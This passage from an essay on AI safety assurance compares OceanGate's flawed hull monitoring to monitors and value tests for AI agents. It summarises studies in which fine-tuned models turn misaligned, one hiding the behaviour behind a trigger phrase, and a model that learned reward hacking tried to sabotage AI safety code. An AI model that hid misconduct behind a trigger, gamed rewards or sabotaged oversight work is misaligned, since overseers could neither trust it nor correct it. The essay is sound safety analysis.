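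The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The first cylinder cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it. Two one-third-scale models for the replacement failed or nearly failed well short of the *Titanic*'s depth. The NTSB puts the depths at 2,800 and 2,500 metres, while the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* gives 3,000 and 3,300. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and switched to a cylinder made of five separately cured layers. To save money, it didn't build a scale model using the new method.

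| Question about the new hull | What OceanGate had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reach the wreck? | Four pressure tests, the deepest to 4,200 metres | Little: this was 9 percent beyond the deepest dives |
| At what depth does it fail? | A calculated depth of about 7,500 metres, assuming perfect material | A test to failure of any hull built this way |
| How many dives will it survive? | Nothing | Repeated tests, normally hundreds or even thousands of cycles |
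| What are the signs of weakening? | Readings from hulls built by other methods | Readings from a hull of this kind as it failed |

Canadian investigators tested material that the builders had trimmed from the end of the cylinder. Its strength around the circumference gave a safety factor of 1.11, below the 1.25 that OceanGate had adopted. The investigators also estimated that a flawless cylinder would have used less than 0.00001 percent of its fatigue life before the last dive, while the real one could have used more than 82 percent, based on the weakest sample. Results from the strongest sample suggested that the hull should have survived. When samples vary this much, a calculation based on ideal material is a poor guide to how long a hull will last.

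When a contractor asked about fatigue modelling, OceanGate replied that its acoustic system would detect damage in real time. Sensors inside the hull counted the sounds of breaking fibres. A former director of engineering told investigators that 30 loud sounds in a dive produced a yellow warning, and 50 produced a red warning, which required the pilot to abort. The count restarted on each dive and excluded sounds at the surface. OceanGate had based the thresholds partly on the cracked first hull and on models built differently. A dead sensor also gave the same reading as a working sensor in a quiet hull, and three of the eight sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive.

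A second system measured strain, the slight deformation of the hull under pressure, for analysis after each dive. On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* was surfacing from its 80th dive, people inside and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Some strain readings jumped at about the same time.

In an undamaged hull, strain rises in proportion to depth. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When the NTSB plotted it against depth, the lines were straight up to dive 80, but on the next three dives some curved in shallow water. The Canadian laboratory found that in August 2021, strain at one gauge rose 21 percent faster between 10 and 300 metres than over the whole dive. Four days after the bang, it rose 98 percent faster. The full-depth slopes from all the dives agreed to within 7 percent, so comparing only those would have missed the change.

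The NTSB thinks layers of the hull probably separated on dive 80. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says it can't determine whether the bang led to the altered readings, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards. This disagreement matters little for the decision to dive again. The hull no longer behaved as it had in the pressure tests, whatever the cause, so those tests no longer applied to it.

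The chief executive looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck. It then spent part of the winter outdoors in freezing temperatures, and in 2023 OceanGate towed it about 2,900 miles in the open ocean instead of carrying it on a ship. The NTSB concludes that the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin. It imploded at about 3,363 metres, a depth it had passed on 13 dives to the wreck. The Maritime Executive reports that the US Coast Guard's engineers thought the failure probably began at the glued joint by the forward dome or in the carbon fibre near it.

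Those 13 successes would have been weak evidence even if the hull had never aged, because they are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of failure as high as 21 percent on each dive. OceanGate took the hull's survival as proof of its strength, as NASA's managers had done with the seals on *Challenger*.

### When monitoring can replace a margin

Monitoring can replace a safety margin only if the warning comes early enough and the operator has to act on it. Each of *Titan*'s monitoring systems failed one of these conditions. The pilot had to abort if the acoustic system gave a red warning, but nobody had shown that this warning would come before the hull failed, and the system never gave one on the dives after the bang. The strain gauges gave 11 months' warning, but OceanGate had set no limit at which it had to stop diving. The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) treats the flawed monitoring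 system and the shift in strain after dive 80 as separate issues.

The first condition amounts to an inequality:

time from warning to failure > time to notice + time to decide + time to reach safety

*Titan* took about two and a half hours to descend to the wreck, so a warning at the bottom would have been useful only if it came long before the failure. With an AI agent, the time between warning and harm may be very short. If an agent can go from its first suspicious step to an irreversible payment in 40 seconds, a monitor that reviews its work every ten minutes is no substitute for a margin. A one-day delay on payments would give the monitor time to catch the problem.

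Developers can also repeat OceanGate's mistake when they set thresholds. If they base a monitor's alarm level on how an earlier model misbehaved, a new model trained differently may fail without triggering the alarm. Developers can plant violations to check that the monitor works, but the new model's own failures may not resemble the planted ones.

To make a warning binding, the developer has to choose the stopping point before anyone sees the readings. It should also let someone who won't lose money or miss a deadline by waiting decide when to restart.

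### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning changes the weights of the model that was tested, and experiments on emergent misalignment show that the effects can spread beyond the training task. After training a model on insecure code, Betley and colleagues found that it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6 percent of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance.

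In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a request began with a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about 50 percent of the time with the phrase and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that training on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, while almost all their answers remained coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so researchers can study it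 with little compute.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause and found an internal feature, associated with morally questionable characters, that became more active in the misaligned models. Retraining one such model on about 120 good examples brought its measured misalignment back to zero.

A later experiment at Anthropic is a reason for caution about this repair. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary chat-based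 safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

Most of these researchers used bad data or tasks that rewarded cheating, so the rates they found don't predict what happens when a customer fine-tunes a model on clean invoices. But Betley and his colleagues didn't expect their result. Under the FAA's rule, a manufacturer may leave an area out of a new assessment if it can show that the change doesn't affect that area. Nobody can yet show this for a fine-tuned model's values, so the developer has to repeat all of its value tests, including those that seem unrelated to the new training.

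### Changes that leave the weights alone

A developer can also change the tested system without training it further, for example by giving the agent a new tool. An agent disposed to finish the job regardless of the consequences can do much more damage with access to a live system than with permission to edit a few checks.

Longer memory changes the agent's situation more gradually. An agent that begins each job afresh can't carry over a bad habit or a password. An agent with permanent memory may read its own note from March that an exception was acceptable and make the same exception in June. Tests that begin with an empty memory don't cover this. A developer could copy the memories of agents that have been in use for months and run the value tests with those memories loaded.

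Adding agents can turn a minor fault into a serious one. As before, r is the average number of further departures from permitted conduct that each departure causes. Suppose r is 0.4 for an agent working alone. The agents then start sharing a message board, and every other agent that sees a departure has a one in 100 chance of copying it. With n other agents, r is 0.4 + 0.01n. In a group of ten, r is 0.49 and departures soon die out. In a group of 61, r reaches 1 and departures no longer die out on average. Tests on one agent, or on ten, would give little sign of this unless the testers measured copying directly.

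### The EU Code's conditions for reassessment

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which also asks for a safety margin, is unusually specific about when an approval no longer holds. Under Measure 7.2, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company's model report to the European Commission's AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would stop being valid.

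Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. It gives five examples:

- one of the listed conditions has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or options have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs;
- customers use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
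- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new findings show that the original tests were materially less valid than the company thought.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. The AI Office receives each update within five business days after the update is confirmed, though a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report.

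Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists possible triggers such as time, training compute, the number of users with access, or new tools. The company doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, much as an aircraft manufacturer can leave out areas that a change doesn't affect.

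The near-miss provision is probably the best part, because it lets an incident at one company cast doubt on another company's model. Similarly, when the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, it can order changes to all of them.

The word "materially" is the weak point, because the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. OceanGate's chief executive could have decided in good faith that a bang and a curved line were not material. The Code also covers customers' fine-tuning poorly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses a tiny fraction of that.

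No company seems to have published the conditions it listed under Measure 7.2, and the Code doesn't generally require companies to publish the full report. The nearest public examples are the triggers for a full assessment in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which predate the Code and concern capabilities.

### Events that should void a value test

Once a test is voided, the developer can no longer use its result to justify the present use of the system, even though the system may still be safe. The developer should restrict or stop that use until it has a new result.

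1. Anyone changes the weights, even for a narrow and harmless purpose. Narrow training can alter conduct broadly, so every value test is void.
2. A customer changes the standing instructions or the names of the tools. Small changes of wording have moved rates of misconduct by tens of percentage points, so the new set-up needs at least a short test.
3. The agent gains a tool, a password or a permission. It now has options that no test offered.
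4. The agent keeps its memory for longer than in the tests, or shares it between jobs. It may act on notes and habits that no tested agent had.
5. More agents work together, or a different model joins them. Misconduct that dies out in a small group may spread in a large one.
6. Somebody removes, replaces or weakens a monitor or filter that was part of the test. The result applied to the combination.
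7. Real jobs turn out to be more demanding than the developer estimated. The margin was a multiple of that estimate, so it may already be gone.
8. A reading moves outside the range that the developer predicted, even if nothing bad has happened. The system may have changed, as *Titan*'s hull had, or the prediction may have been wrong from the start.
9. The model, or one trained in a similar way, causes a serious incident or comes close to it. The two may share the flaw, and the tests failed to reveal it.
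10. The test questions enter the training data, or the model starts to recognise the test much more often. The score may then reflect familiarity with the test.
11. The expiry date passes. Some changes go unnoticed, and a fixed date forces somebody to look for them.
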